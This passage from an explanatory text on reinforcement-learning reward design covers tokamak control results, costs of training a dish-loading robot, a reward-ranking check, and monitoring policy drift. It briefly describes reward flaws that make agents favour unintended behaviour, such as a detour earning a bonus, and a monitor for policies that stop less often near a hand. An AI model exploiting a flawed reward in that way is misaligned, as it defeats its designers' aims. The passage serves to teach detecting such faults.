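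In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) then made the reward more demanding. The original reward gave the maximum score for any shape error below 0.5 cm and a score of 0.1 at 5 cm. On a simple task, holding the plasma in its starting shape, networks trained with this reward had an average error of 0.57 cm in simulation. Greater precision would have raised their score very little, since they were already close to the 0.5 cm threshold. When the team required zero error for the maximum score and gave 0.1 at 2.5 cm, the average error fell to 0.20 cm.

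The same change caused trouble on a harder task. In a "snowflake" plasma, two points where the shaping magnetic field cancels out, called X-points, have to lie close together. The team applied the stricter scoring to the positions of these points and averaged five training runs for each approach:

| Reward for the X-points | X-point error | Shape error | Current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 cm | 1.12 cm | 0.85% |
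| Original, with extra training | 0.54 cm | 0.72 cm | 0.50% |
| Original, then strict | 0.29 cm | 0.85 cm | 0.72% |
| Strict from the start | 1.20 cm | 4.54 cm | 6.14% |

When trained with the strict reward from the start, the network typically failed to bring in the second X-point and received almost no reward from which to learn how. A network that had already learned the task could use the strict reward to refine its behavior. The best reward for the same task therefore depended on how far training had progressed.

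The improvements carried over only partly to the real machine. On the simple task, the strict reward halved the shape error in simulation, from 0.35 to 0.18 cm, but on TCV the error rose from 0.70 to 0.86 cm. These figures come from single experiments, and unusual plasma conditions may explain the result. For the snowflake, the X-point error on TCV fell from 3.66 cm with an earlier controller to 1.74 cm, though the network lost control of the plasma after about 0.6 seconds. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the simulator and the machine now matters more than further gains in simulation.

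Using a language model to search for a reward would be a poor choice here because it would require too much simulation. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of the simulator for one to three days to train each controller, which is at least 120,000 simulator-hours. A search that trained 80 policies at that scale would need about 10 million simulator-hours.

More recent work reduces the need for retraining. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 120 shapes from past experiments at the American tokamak DIII-D, changing the target every quarter of a second. The network can follow a changing sequence of shapes without further training, and the team has demonstrated this on the real device. They also switched off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training episode so that the network can tolerate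 some sensor failures.

### Costing a household robot

Suppose a company wants a two-armed robot to clear a table and load the dishwasher. The company already has a general robot model that can pick up objects. The invented hourly prices in this example are $40 for an operator, $10 for use of the robot, $20 for someone to compare recordings, $100 for an engineer and $2 for a graphics processor. Each training run takes 200 processor-hours, so it costs $400.

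| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 300, at 4 minutes each including clearing up | $1,000 |
| Practice with an operator present | 600 attempts, at 4 minutes each | $2,000 |
| Training after the demonstrations and after two rounds of practice | 3 runs | $1,200 |
| Comparisons of recorded attempts | 2,000, at 30 seconds each | $333 |
| Building a simulated kitchen | 200 hours of engineering | $20,000 |
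| Tuning a reward by hand in the simulator | 20 revisions, each with one run and 3 hours of engineering | $14,000 |
| Searching for a reward with a language model in the simulator | 80 runs and 10 hours of engineering | $33,000 |

A program can't easily tell from camera images whether a glass is secure in the rack, but an operator can see it at a glance and label the attempt a success or failure. People can demonstrate the task, and the robot doesn't have to outperform them. The table therefore points to demonstrations followed by practice using the labels, for $4,200. If customers also care about neatness, which the success labels don't capture, comparing the recorded attempts adds only $333. Tuning a reward by hand would cost $34,000, including the simulator, and the search would cost $53,000.

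These totals depend heavily on the price of a training run. If the company already had a fast simulator and each run cost $4, tuning by hand would cost $6,080 and the search $1,320. The search replaces engineers' time with computation, so it is cheaper than tuning by hand when a run costs less than about $83. At $1,320, it would also cost less than the demonstrations and practice, provided the behaviour worked in a real kitchen.

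It is harder to choose between demonstrations and comparisons on price. One demonstration costs $3.33, as much as 20 comparisons, and in Palan and colleagues' simulations a single demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, so neither is clearly better value. The first few demonstrations are probably worth much more than their price, because without them the robot would have no behavior worth comparing.

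The most expensive requirement to test is that the robot must not injure anyone. If all 600 practice attempts pass without an accident, the company can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below 0.5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 attempts without an accident. These would take 20,000 hours and cost $1 million, and the company would have to repeat them after every change to the policy. It is far cheaper to limit the force and speed of the arms in the software that drives the motors, where the policy can't override the limits.

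### Checking a reward

Some faults are visible before anyone trains an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score for how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches people's. A simple score of this kind takes the number of pairs that both rank the same way, subtracts the number they rank in opposite ways and divides by the total. Three walks from cell 2 of the corridor are enough to expose the bonus of 0.5 for each step right:

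| Walk | People's ranking | Return from the task reward | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | Best | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| One step left, then to the goal | Middle | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Left to the wall, then staying there | Worst | 0 | 0 |

The task reward ranks all three pairs as people do, so it scores 1. With the bonus, the detour ranks above the direct route, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. This takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no training.

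Unlike the selection guides, this check is supported by evidence from practitioners. In a study of 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient made them 41% more likely to choose a reward that led to good policies and reduced their perceived mental workload by a factor of 1.5. 82% preferred having it. In a second study, described in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people tuned a reward for a landing task. Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time when the designers had used the coefficient and 20% when they hadn't. Both figures have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

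The check covers only the trajectories that people rank. If the sample had left out the detour, the faulty bonus would have scored a perfect 1. Designers should therefore include odd and unsuccessful behaviour in the sample, and repeat the ranking with recordings of the trained agent.

After training, the designer needs to test the policy in conditions that were not used to choose the reward. Knox reports a study by Booth and colleagues in which experts designed rewards for a small game about finding food and water. 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards. One tried a reward that gave an average score of 138,092 with a particular learning algorithm, then settled on another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. 53% submitted rewards whose optimal policies did badly when the food and water were 15 steps apart. Testing on a larger map and with a second algorithm could have caught both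 problems.

A program can also watch for sudden changes in behaviour. Roy describes a 2022 proposal by Alexander Pan and colleagues to compare each new policy with one that people have examined and trust, and to flag large differences. The KL divergence is one way to measure the difference. If the trusted robot stops 99% of the time when a hand comes near, and a new version stops only 60% of the time, the divergence is 1.2 nats. If the only change is that the new version picks up a plate before a glass 60% of the time instead of 50%, the divergence is 0.02 nats.

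An average over all situations could hide the dangerous change. If a hand comes near on one step in a thousand, the change adds only about 0.001 to the average, so the program should also check important situations separately. People can use a warning to choose which recordings to watch, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a policy that improves on the trusted one has to differ from it. Roy suggests that they then look at each part of the reward separately to find which one is causing the new behaviour.

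### When to change the method or the task

Several patterns suggest that a method is wrong for the task, and that more tuning won't help:

- The return stays flat even with longer episodes. The agent needs demonstrations, shaping or an easier start.
- The return from shaping rises while the return from the task reward falls. The shaping is competing with the task, so the designer should remove it or convert it into a potential.
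- Each new weight fixes one requirement and breaks another. Constraints are likely to work better.
- Judges often disagree about which attempt is better. More comparisons would average over their different aims, so it is better to ask what each judge values and treat those aims separately.
- Results improve in simulation but not on the real machine. The simulator needs work before the reward does.

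Changing what the agent can do is sometimes easier than changing its reward. Roy notes that engineers usually control the actions, observations and length of a time step as well as the reward. Removing a harmful action is more reliable than penalising it, and a smaller set of actions also speeds up learning.

Where training episodes start also affects how quickly a network learns. In one of Tracey and colleagues' tasks, the network had to stretch the plasma, move it and change its shape in sequence, so the network couldn't practise the later stages until it got through the early ones. They split the task into three parts and let some copies of the simulator start at each part. With the same reward, training reached a score of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

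A longer time step can make a long-delayed reward usable. Suppose the kitchen robot acts ten times a second, takes three minutes to load the dishwasher and is rewarded only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is discounted to about a hundred-millionth of its value at the start of the task, so the first movements have almost no effect on the return. If the policy chooses among ready-made movements that last a second each, such as reaching for a plate, the reward keeps 16% of its value. The robot loses some fine control, but its designers may no longer need to write a dense reward.
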